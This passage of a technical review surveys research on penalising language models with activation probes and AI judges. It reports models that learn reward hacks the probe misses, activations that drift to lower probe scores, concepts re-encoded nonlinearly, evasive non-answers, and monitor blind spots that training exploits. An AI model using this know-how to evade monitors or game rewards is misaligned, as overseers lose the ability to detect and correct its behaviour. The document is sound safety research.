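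Across all the runs with a probe penalty, the model's text changed first. The model learned to hack in ways that the probe would have missed even on the starting model. The activations shifted to lower the score further only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. A developer who examined only the final model would see both effects but not which came first.

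The penalty seems to contribute to this drift, even without a gradient through the probe. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, some models still learned hacks that the probe missed, but their activations showed no drift, so learning to hack doesn't produce it by itself.

The selection term could plausibly lower the probe's scores as a side effect. An update that makes a flagged response less probable weakens the computations that led to it, and the probe may be reading some of those same computations. The model's activations on similar text would then score lower, and this effect could accumulate over hundreds of steps. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Fel and colleagues have tested this explanation.

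### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement may arise because the studies measured different things. Fel and colleagues tested whether the original probe could still separate good responses from bad ones, using responses written before training or held out from it. Wong and colleagues measured how far the probe's scores had moved. If every response's score fell by 0.24, drift would be −0.24 but AUROC wouldn't change. With detached scores, Countdown's balanced accuracy fell to 0.87–0.90, which could partly reflect such a shift. Drift could also be confined to new types of hack, in which case a test on the starting model's responses would miss it.

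The probes also differed in their training data and initial accuracy. Fel and colleagues' Countdown probe was trained on the starting model's own attempts at the task and began with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on general examples of deception and had an AUROC of only 0.84 on the coding task. But a better probe did not reliably prevent drift. When Wong and colleagues fitted one to hacks from three earlier training runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 and suppressed hacking. There was no drift in repeats of those three runs, but the average drift in runs with new random seeds was −0.32. This protection was extremely narrow, because the seed mainly determines the order of the training problems.

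Run length is another possible explanation. The coding runs lasted 400 updates and drift appeared late in them, whereas Fel and colleagues made their main comparisons at 150 and 50 updates. The experiments also differed in how easily the model could earn reward honestly. In Countdown, it could learn the pattern and solve almost every puzzle, and in the harmfulness experiment, it could refuse. The starting model solved only 20% of the coding problems, so hacking offered a much larger gain. With easier problems, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the hard set. This fits Nanda's expectation that training follows the easiest available path.

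The reward formulas suggest one more explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of either group. Suppose four attempts at a coding problem all fail but compile, so each earns 0.5, and the probe flags one of them. Subtracting 3 from that attempt gives rewards of −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58. A penalty of 0.03 would give the same advantages. When the task reward doesn't vary within a group, the update comes entirely from the probe, however small the penalty. This happens when every attempt fails or when every attempt hacks successfully. Wong and colleagues saw the activations begin to shift at the stage when every attempt hacked successfully.

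Dropping the flagged attempt instead leaves three equal rewards, which produce no update. This would explain why that method caused no drift. Fel and colleagues' Countdown penalty also avoids the problem, because they scaled it in proportion to the spread of task rewards within the group. If all 32 attempts earn the same task reward, the penalty is zero.

The harmfulness experiment fits this explanation less well. The score supplied the whole reward throughout, yet the original probe still ranked answers almost as well as before. Perhaps 50 updates were too few, or perhaps refusing raised the score so easily that exploiting the probe's errors would have added nothing. Running the Countdown experiment with a constant penalty, and measuring drift on the trained model's own responses, would help distinguish these possibilities.

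### Penalties on written reasoning

A penalty can also act on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. According to Wong and colleagues, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising reward hacking with a monitor that reads this text can fail to stop the hacking and can lead the model to obscure it in its reasoning. They also cite *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the same may happen when the monitor reads only the final output. A developer who penalises only answers could therefore unintentionally change the reasoning they meant to keep for monitoring.

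These findings concern text, not activations, so they are not evidence that a penalty shifts internal representations. They are closer to the first stage Wong and colleagues observed in their runs, when the words changed before anything else.

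## How a concept moves away from a probe and what refitting recovers

When Fel and colleagues trained models on an attached score, the original probe lost most of its accuracy, but a refitted linear probe recovered it. The information was still in the activations, but its form had changed. A network small enough to solve by hand shows how training can move information away from a probe.

### How a blocked concept grows back

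Fel and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers. An encoder turns the inputs into activations, z = Wx, and a head turns the activations into a prediction, w·z. The inputs contain core features and one unwanted feature, u, which also helps with the task. The experimenter trains the network to use all of these features, then deletes the direction that encodes u. The head now receives Pz, where P removes that direction and keeps the rest, and training continues with P fixed. Deleting the direction is equivalent to penalising it infinitely strongly.

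Let δ be the prediction minus the correct answer. Gradient descent then changes W_u, the part of the encoder that reads u, at the rate

−(Pw) · E[δu]

Here Pw is the part of the head that survives the deletion. It can't be zero, because the head reads the core features through it. E[δu] measures how strongly the error correlates with the unwanted feature u. Before the deletion it is zero, since a fully trained linear network has no remaining error that u could predict. After the deletion, the prediction lacks u's contribution, so the error correlates strongly with u. Neither factor depends on how much of the new encoding already exists, so regrowth starts immediately.

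Suppose there is one core feature c, the correct answer is c + u, and both features are independent with variance 1. The encoder stores c in the first coordinate and u in the second, and the head adds them. If the experimenter deletes the second coordinate, the prediction becomes c, the error is −u, and E[δu] is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the first coordinate from c to c + 0.1u. The weight of u in the prediction then recovers as follows:

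| Training step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of u (1.00 before the deletion) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The old encoding in the second coordinate does not change, because no gradient passes through the deletion. A probe for u along the old direction in Pz detects nothing, but a new linear probe recovers u from the first coordinate.

That coordinate now carries both features, so deleting it too would remove c. Fel and colleagues show that, in general, the new encoding grows along Pw, the direction through which the head already reads the core features, so a second deletion soon after the first also damages the network's legitimate knowledge.

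If the error is unrelated to the concept, E[δu] is zero and nothing regrows. Similarly, in the earlier reweighting illustration, a calibrated score stayed trustworthy as long as the task did not reward misbehaviour. In both models, the problem arises because the objective still rewards what the probe penalises.

Regrowth can also be slow if the core features can partly replace the concept. Suppose u has a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of core features. The network first recovers most of its performance by using those features, and only later shifts back to u. This second phase is 19 times slower. In a simplified version with constant rates, a run that stops at the best moment has recovered 96% of the lost performance but only 55% of its reliance on u. A short fine-tuning run may therefore look better than a long one with the same penalty.

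These results are exact for the linear network. For residual networks, the design that language models use, Fel and colleagues prove that every block below the deletion receives a similar push to rebuild the concept. In their experiments on large models, concepts move as this result predicts, but the experiments do not test the formula for the rate.

### Three outcomes in a bird classifier

Fel and colleagues tested a real network on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs of land birds and water birds. In their version, the 2,066 training images show every water bird over water and every land bird over land, so a classifier can label them correctly from the background alone. The test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, DINOv2, an image model from Meta, had 51.6% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

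To reduce the classifier's reliance on the background, the researchers then took the average difference in activations between images of the same birds over water and over land, and penalised the classifier for changing its output when activations moved along that direction. When they applied the penalty to the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%. In some runs, the original direction stopped detecting the background, and it failed in three different ways.

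When the penalty stayed on the original direction throughout training, the network started to encode the background along another one. Recomputing the penalised direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. A linear probe can follow a concept that moves this way if it is refitted.

**Erasure.** Some penalties multiply how strongly the output responds to the background direction by how far the activation lies along it. Training can bring this product to zero by reducing the first factor, so that the classifier ignores the background, or the second, so that the activations no longer encode it. With a penalty of this kind and a regularly recomputed direction, the activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird, and even a refitted nonlinear probe could not tell them apart. A failed probe doesn't usually prove that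 information is gone, but this probe was more powerful than the classifier's own head, so the head could not have used whatever remained.

The third outcome, a nonlinear code, appeared when the researchers applied LEACE at the ninth layer. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could read about a concept. At that layer, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for the background and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could read the background again.

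A small example shows how a concept can be invisible to every linear probe. Let u be the concept and c a core feature, each either +1 or −1, and suppose the network stores c and the product u·c:

| u | c | Stored product u·c |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The stored product and c each average zero for both values of u, so no weighted sum of them can separate those values. But multiplying the product by c recovers u exactly, and later layers with ordinary nonlinear units can approximate that multiplication.

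The outcomes call for different readers:

| What happened to the concept | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a new direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| Became a nonlinear code | Fails | Fails at that layer, works later | Works |
| Disappeared from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Erasure may be welcome for a photograph's background, but for harmfulness it could be a serious loss, since refusals depend on recognising harm. Fel and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. For example, a larger model might spread a concept over several layers or tokens, which would require other kinds of probe.

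Sycophancy showed a milder version of the first outcome. Fel and colleagues applied a reliance penalty while training OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on preference data that normally makes it more sycophantic. The penalty kept sycophancy near its starting level while the model still learned from the data. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed at 1.0. Most of the movement happened in the first training steps, with little after that.

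### Frozen probes and updated probes

Blocking a direction is an extreme intervention. Libon and colleagues tested the more usual case of a penalty on a probe's score in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Using an attached score, they compared a frozen probe, whose weights never change, with one that they updated after every step of training. (A frozen probe still reads the changing model, unlike a probe on a frozen copy.)

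For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. In each of 50 training steps, the model answered a batch of prompts and received a penalty of max(0, 1 + score) on every token, where a positive probe score indicates harm. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions helped preserve the model's abilities. The researchers updated the probe by running the same labelled answers through the current model and continuing the fit.

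With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Harmfulness, rated from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. This happened because the activations of harmful and harmless answers all shifted in the direction that lowered the probe's score.

Suppose harmful answers score +2 and get a penalty of 3, while harmless ones score −2 and get no penalty. If every activation shifts so that scores fall by 3, harmful answers score −1 and harmless ones −5. Both penalties are then zero, even though the model can still write the same harmful answers. The two groups are still four points apart, so a refitted probe can place its boundary between them at −3. Harmful answers then score +2 again and the penalty returns. With refitting, a uniform shift avoids the penalty only briefly, which leaves more pressure on the model to write different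 answers.

Updating the probe during training substantially reduced harmfulness, with little loss of general ability. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over that training. Discarding the probe after each step and fitting a new one from scratch worked about as well, so the benefit comes from refitting to the current activations rather than from adjusting the probe gradually.

A uniform shift can't be the full explanation, however, because it would leave AUROC unchanged. When Fel and colleagues ran this method, the original probe's AUROC fell sharply, even with a fixed training probe. Training had therefore also worsened the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless answers. The two research groups tested different text, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

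### Evasive answers and honest ones

The trained models gave less harmful responses but rarely refused. In the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama described a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. It answered a request to plan fake customer reviews with a list of bare numbers. Other responses looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken text.

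If m in the equation s = m + e stands for harmful help, then m did fall. But the probe did not measure whether an answer was clear or useful, so training relied largely on the KL penalty to preserve those qualities, and the penalty covered only ordinary instructions. The unusual answers had the advantage of staying about as harmless after the model's refusal direction was removed. Removing it raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama, but changed it by only −0.03 to +0.07 in the models trained with updated probes, so their harmlessness evidently did not depend on that direction.

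The honesty experiment went better. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes fitted on examples of instructed deception. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones. Responses stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model made up whistleblowers, while a trained one wrote that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

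With 100 prompts, each honesty figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.75 could be chance. The researchers also chose the checkpoints by their honesty on MASK, which somewhat inflates the results, but the rise from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large to explain this way. Because the MASK prompts differ from the training data, the probes' influence extended beyond the examples used to fit them.

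### Why both claims about monitoring are true

After training models with updated probes, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes. For harmfulness, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two starting models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. Libon and colleagues conclude that training preserved monitorability. Fel and colleagues, using the same method, report that the original probe failed. The two claims are compatible because a newly fitted probe can work even when the old one fails. Fel and colleagues' refitted probes reached 0.84–0.86, close to Libon and colleagues' results.

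Fel and colleagues found that after 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04, about as much as without a harm penalty, so there was little sign of a nonlinear code. Refitting would therefore give a developer a working monitor again.

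A successful refit also doesn't show that a model behaves well. Libon and colleagues found that fresh probes worked about equally well on models trained with frozen probes, which still complied with harmful requests. Conversely, another of the trained Llama's answers was a harmless dessert recipe, yet a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The model still represented the dangerous sense of the word, or at least something the probe associated with it.

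The results also depend on the test data. The 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty was measured on the kind of instructed deception used to fit the probes. On MASK, where the model's honesty had improved, fresh probes reached only 0.69–0.72. Training didn't cause much of this weakness, since a probe on the starting model reached 0.73. But a developer auditing the model in such situations would have a poor monitor both before and after training.

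Wehner and Fritz found that the training method can matter more than whether a probe is involved. After training Gemma-3-1B, they tested three kinds of toxicity probe: the probe that supplied the training signal, original probes kept out of training, and probes refitted on the trained model.

| Training | Training probe, AUROC | Held-out original probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
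| DPO, labels from one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe penalty | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

In the supervised runs, the penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of the probe that supplied it, and refitting the probe restored its accuracy. In the DPO runs, labels from a text classifier, which doesn't use activations, surprisingly damaged the probes more than labels from a probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's preferences favors keeping the features that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

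That explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence is thin. Each row comes from one training run, and the classifier left fewer toxic answers, 11% compared with 14–15%. If the researchers computed AUROC on 100 answers, as they did for the toxicity rate, 11 toxic examples would give a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.866 and 0.938 could easily be noise. Fel and colleagues found no such damage when they trained on labels from a text-based judge; the original harmfulness probe stayed at 0.86–0.87.

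### How often to refit

Frequently refitting a probe to follow a moving concept can backfire, as a second small network in Fel and colleagues' work shows. The network has six core features and one unwanted feature, with one nonlinear block below the point where a direction is deleted and another above it. Every K steps, the experimenters found the direction that currently encoded the unwanted feature and switched to deleting that one.

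When K was 20 or more, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the unwanted feature between refits, and a linear probe then explained 90–93% of that feature's variance. Each new deletion also removed core information, and accuracy fell to about 0.50 immediately afterwards, although the core features alone would have allowed 0.652.

When K was 10 or less, linear probes detected almost none of the unwanted feature, with an R² of at most 0.014, so a developer using them would have concluded that it was gone. But a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.99, and accuracy just after a new deletion was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.806 with all features available. The network was still using the unwanted feature almost perfectly, through a product with the core features like the one in the table of u and c.

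How often the probe is refit affects whether the model ends up encoding the concept linearly or nonlinearly. A linear encoding grows quickly because the head can read it immediately. A nonlinear encoding grows slowly because it is useful only after the layers above have learned to decode it, and decoding it helps little while it is weak. Each refit removes the linear encoding but leaves the nonlinear one intact, so the nonlinear encoding prevails when refits are frequent.

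The exact boundary isn't reliable, because the comparison of different values of K used one random seed. In a related experiment with five seeds, refitting every 20 steps also ended in a nonlinear code. For the first 500 steps, a linear probe had an average R² of 0.89–0.98 just before each refit, but by the end its R² was 0.12–0.27, while a nonlinear probe's was 0.95–0.96. So a refitting interval that seems to work in a short run may fail in a longer one.

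Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every step, yet fresh linear probes still worked. This could be because they penalised the concept instead of deleting it, and trained for only 50 steps, while the nonlinear code in the five-seed experiment took about 700 to develop. Their objective also contained no task reward for harmful answers, so E[δu] in the formula for regrowth would be small, and training would put little pressure on the model to encode harmfulness in a form that the probes miss but later layers can use. Reward hacking is different because it increases the task reward. This explanation is inferred from the two sets of results, and a longer experiment with frequent refits and a reward for misbehaviour would test it.

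Fel and colleagues suggest checking the network's behaviour as well as its activations. In the small network, if accuracy just after a new deletion is higher than the core features alone allow, the network must still be using the unwanted feature. The linear probe could not have detected this when refitted every 10 steps or more often.

### When repeated refitting settles

Refitting could in principle go on forever, with the model changing after every update and the probe being refitted to match. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of process for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then refits its model on the new borrowers, and the cycle repeats.

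They call a predictor performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Refitting a stable predictor returns the same predictor. Their main theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data move when the predictor changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the fitting loss, and a larger γ means the loss rises faster away from the best predictor. β limits how quickly the gradient of that loss can change with the data or the predictor. If the condition holds, each round of refitting multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Otherwise, refitting may diverge or cycle.

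To apply this to a probe, suppose refitting places an alarm threshold at the average activation along one axis. With squared loss, γ and β are both 1. Suppose training against a threshold t moves that average to −1 + εt:

| Refit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, ε = 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Threshold, ε = 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Never settles |

When ε is 1, the model always moves its activations one unit below the current threshold, so each refit moves the threshold down but never far enough to reach them. Anything that ties the activations to their starting position makes ε smaller and helps the process converge.

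The theorem doesn't directly cover the experiments with language models. It assumes that the data depend only on the current predictor, whereas a language model's activations also depend on every earlier probe that shaped its weights. It also assumes that the loss is strongly curved in every direction, which isn't true of the loss that Libon and colleagues used to fit their linear probes. The theorem is still useful for showing that convergence depends on how strongly the model reacts to the probe, not only on how often someone refits the probe.

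A probe that has stopped changing between refits can still be wrong, because stability means only that it fits the current activations as well as its type and labels allow. Suppose a probe is refitted after every update on the same stored examples of outright lies. If the model replaces its lies with misleading omissions while its activations on the stored examples stay the same, each refit returns the same probe, which misses every omission. In the small network with frequent refits, linear probes settled near an R² of zero because no linear probe could do better, even though the network was using the feature.

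Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means achieving the lowest loss after accounting for the predictor's effect on the data. Even a performatively optimal probe might not suit a developer, because the loss measures how well the probe predicts its labels. A probe could reach a very low loss by pushing the model into a state where the labelled examples are easy to classify, regardless of what the model does on other inputs.

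### When a direction moves but the probe still works

The angle between a concept's old and new directions is a poor warning sign that a probe has stopped working. In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues measured the direction as the difference between average harmful and harmless activations, before and after training. When the reward came from a frozen copy, this direction turned by about 50 degrees on Mistral, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. With an attached score, the direction turned slightly more, by up to 62 degrees, and the original probe failed.

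Suppose activations have two coordinates, with honest answers averaging (0, 0) and lies averaging (2, 0). A probe scores each answer by its first coordinate and flags scores above 1 as lies. If training moves the lies to (2, 2.4), the direction from honest answers to lies turns by 50 degrees, but the probe's scores don't change. If training instead moves both groups 3 units to the left, to (−3, 0) and (−1, 0), the direction stays the same, but the probe misses the lies. Telling these cases apart requires testing the probe on labelled examples.

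Probes that detect the same property may also point in very different directions from the start. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on different samples of the same data, and their average cosine similarity was 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. A refitted probe could therefore differ this much from the original only because it was fitted on different examples.

Internal features change in ordinary training too. Anthropic examined this in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features with recognisable meanings. Researchers amplified or suppressed individual features and observed what the model did. The features' causal effects often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which made it difficult to explain changes in behaviour by which features had become more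 or less active.

This finding concerns what features do, not how well they detect anything. It makes a score harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that probes on the model stopped working. For instance, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code often made an early version of the model refuse, even though the feature was active when the model misbehaved. If such effects change during training, the same level of activity may mean something different at the end than at the beginning.

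Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal for this model, so a probe penalty can't have caused the changes. But the measurements did influence the model indirectly, because researchers monitored the features during training and sometimes fixed problems they found that way. To find out how much of a probe's drift comes from training on its score, a developer would need a comparison run without the score. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment included such a run, and the original probe kept its accuracy there.

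## Which probe errors training can exploit

Two probes can make the same number of mistakes before training but have different effects once their scores enter the reward. If a probe misses one lie in ten at random, every kind of lie is equally likely to be caught. If it always misses the same kind of lie, training can make that kind more common until the probe catches almost no lies.

### Why random errors average out

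Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a grader errs at random. Suppose a monitor flags bad responses with probability TPR (the true positive rate, or recall) and good ones with probability FPR (the false positive rate), and nothing else about a response affects the flag. The difference in flag rates is

J = TPR − FPR

A monitor that reverses 10% of the true labels has a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With 30% reversed, J is 0.4. With 50% reversed, J is 0 and the flags contain no information.

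A single flag from a monitor that is wrong 30% of the time is weak evidence. But over 100 pairs, each with one good and one bad response, the bad responses receive an average of 0.4 more flags per pair, with a standard error of 0.065. The errors make each update noisier without pushing the model in any consistent direction. In Rad and colleagues' idealised version of GRPO, bad answers disappear at a rate proportional to J, the monitor's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. If J is negative, training makes the model worse.

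Real training runs fit this only partly. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. With a KL penalty, a smaller J leaves the model closer to where it began.

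### Simulated monitors and real ones

Wong and colleagues compared random monitor errors with real ones by training Qwen3-4B in their coding environment, using ten random seeds for each set-up. The real errors came from the probe fitted on general examples of deception and from a language model judge, Qwen3 235B. The random errors came from simulated monitors, which randomly reversed enough of the responses' true labels to be 90%, 70% or 50% accurate.

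On labelled responses before training, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. The model still learned to cheat in most runs with either monitor. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at improving the model's actual programming ability.

Accuracy depends on the share of test responses that are bad, so J gives a fairer comparison. The probe caught 51% of the cheating with 9.6% false alarms, for a J of 0.41, almost the same as the 70% monitor's. The judge caught 67% with 3.5% false alarms, for a J of 0.64. The judge separated cheating from honest work much better than the 70% monitor but was no more effective in training.

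Wong and colleagues relate the simulated monitors' results to the average reward for cheating. A successful cheat earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and each flag costs 3. With the 90% monitor, cheating earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating usually breaks out, and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten, so it earns

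0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more reward. The same calculation for the 70% monitor gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for trying, so a monitor can be too weak even if its errors are random. Without a monitor, cheating earns 1.95 more than trying, so a monitor works only if 3 × J exceeds 1.95. That requires a J above 0.65, or an accuracy above 82.5%. By this estimate the 70% monitor should fail too, so doing as well as the real monitors is a low bar.

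The calculation is very different if a monitor makes the same errors every time. Suppose the model has ten equally common ways to cheat. One monitor misses a random tenth of all cheating. Another always catches nine of the ways and never catches the last. Both wrongly flag a tenth of honest attempts.

| Type of response | Average reward, random misses | Average reward, recurring misses |
|---|---|---|
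| Honest attempt | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First nine ways to cheat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tenth way to cheat | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Both monitors are 90% accurate and have a Youden's J of 0.8. If a monitor's misses are random, every way of cheating gets less reward on average than honest work. But if the monitor always misses the same one of ten ways to cheat, that method gets almost three times the reward of honest work, and the monitor's recall falls from 90% towards zero as the method spreads.

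A simulated monitor's error rate also stays constant however the model changes, which is an advantage no real monitor has. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the real monitors' failure came from existing errors and how much from errors that appeared during training.

### Which recurring errors training selects

Many recurring errors do little harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors into an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. The most harmful mistake for such a checker is to accept a wrong answer. The counterpart for a misalignment probe is to miss a bad response, since either mistake can let a bad response earn as much as a good one. Qwen3-1.7B, which began with 20.6% of answers correct, ended as follows:

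| Error built into the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer that contains keyword A | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains keyword B | 0.6% |

Keyword A tended to appear with sound reasoning, so rewarding the keyword stalled the model's progress but did not reverse it. Keyword B appeared with a style of answer that was usually wrong. When the checker accepted keyword B only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it. A wrong answer containing the keyword then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1.

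Whether training can exploit an error depends on the model as well as the monitor, because the model must produce the favoured behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues tried many three-word phrases as triggers with another model, OLMo3-7B. Two were about equally associated with wrong answers. One appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses, and rewarding it reduced correct answers to 2%. The other appeared in 5.9%, and rewarding it still left the model with 89% correct answers, close to its result with a perfect checker. Similarly, a chat-tuned Qwen model never wrote keyword B during training and learned as if the checker had no flaw.

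The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer errors at first. Accuracy can still separate very bad monitors from very good ones, but it is little help in comparing those in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse and those with 92% or more improved it.

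Some recurring errors cancel out in GRPO. Suppose a probe scores every response about medicine 0.3 too high. The average score of a group of responses to a medical question also rises by 0.3, so no advantage changes. Such an error affects training only if its size differs between responses to the same prompt.

An error can also do harm without the model having to discover it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model on wrong reference answers taken from its own mistakes. The model received 149% more reward than with correct references because it already tended to give those answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 points across five mathematics tests when every reference was wrong. The equivalent error in a probe would be a blind spot for the kind of misbehaviour the model already tends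 towards.

### Fitting the probe to the cheating it will meet

If fitting a probe on general data leaves it with blind spots, a developer could fit it on cheating from the training environment. The probe that Wong and colleagues fitted on three earlier runs was 93.5% accurate and caught 92% of the cheating in held-out examples. Using it as a penalty suppressed cheating, but only repeats of those three runs were free of the drift described earlier. In the seven runs with new seeds, where drift averaged −0.32, the trained model's activations lowered the probe's scores even though cheating never took over. These runs used an easier set of problems, on which models cheat less anyway, so the probe may not be the only reason cheating never took over.

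A separate run shows how this kind of drift can weaken a probe. Wong and colleagues set the threshold of the general deception probe so low that it flagged about 60% of responses at the start. The model never cheated, so all these flags were false alarms. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing. In terms of s = m + e, m stayed at zero throughout, so the score fell only because the error fell. The probe had become more accurate on the model's current responses, but when the researchers tested it on labelled cheating from other runs, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the training run would have seen good behaviour and fewer false alarms, but no sign that the probe had become worse at detecting cheating.

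The gap between test data and training is larger in the biography environment, where the model writes short biographies and can raise its reward by inventing details. In labelled examples, a probe fitted on an existing dataset of invented facts caught 68% of the biographies with invented details and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. It caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training. If its false alarm rate stayed at 32%, its J fell from 0.36 to about zero, meaning its flags no longer distinguished cheating from honest work.

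This drop doesn't prove the model learned to avoid the probe, because cheating that emerges in training may differ from the labelled examples for other reasons. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker's success at rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger, although nobody had trained those models against the checker. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to measure the same probe's recall on cheating from a training run that the probe did not influence.

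### Whether a second monitor is independent

A developer might keep a second monitor out of training to check the first, but this helps less if the two make similar errors. If each monitor misses 10% of cheating and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the errors of nine leading language-model judges were so similar that together the judges were worth about two independent votes.

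Correlated errors matter more after training. If the nine judges' errors were all equally correlated, and together the judges were worth two independent votes, the correlation would be about 0.44. With two monitors that have this correlation and each miss 10% of cheating, about 5% of cheating would get past both, which is half of what the first monitor misses. If training then eliminates all the cheating the first monitor catches, the second monitor's recall falls from 90% to about 50%, even though its score never affected the model.

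Wong and colleagues observed a similar drop. In the first three runs that they trained against the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. They then gave responses from these runs to three judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12–48% |

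The intervals are wide because there were only three runs, but each excludes zero. All the judges used the same instructions, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or different instructions might have done better. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a second judge is independent just because it comes from another company.

The choice of judge affected the outcome of training, but tests beforehand would not have predicted the difference. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B performed almost identically on labelled responses, with accuracies of 85% and 86% and a recall of 67% each. After training with GLM as the judge, the model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen and about 12% before training. Letting the judges reason before answering made Qwen more robust but GLM less so.

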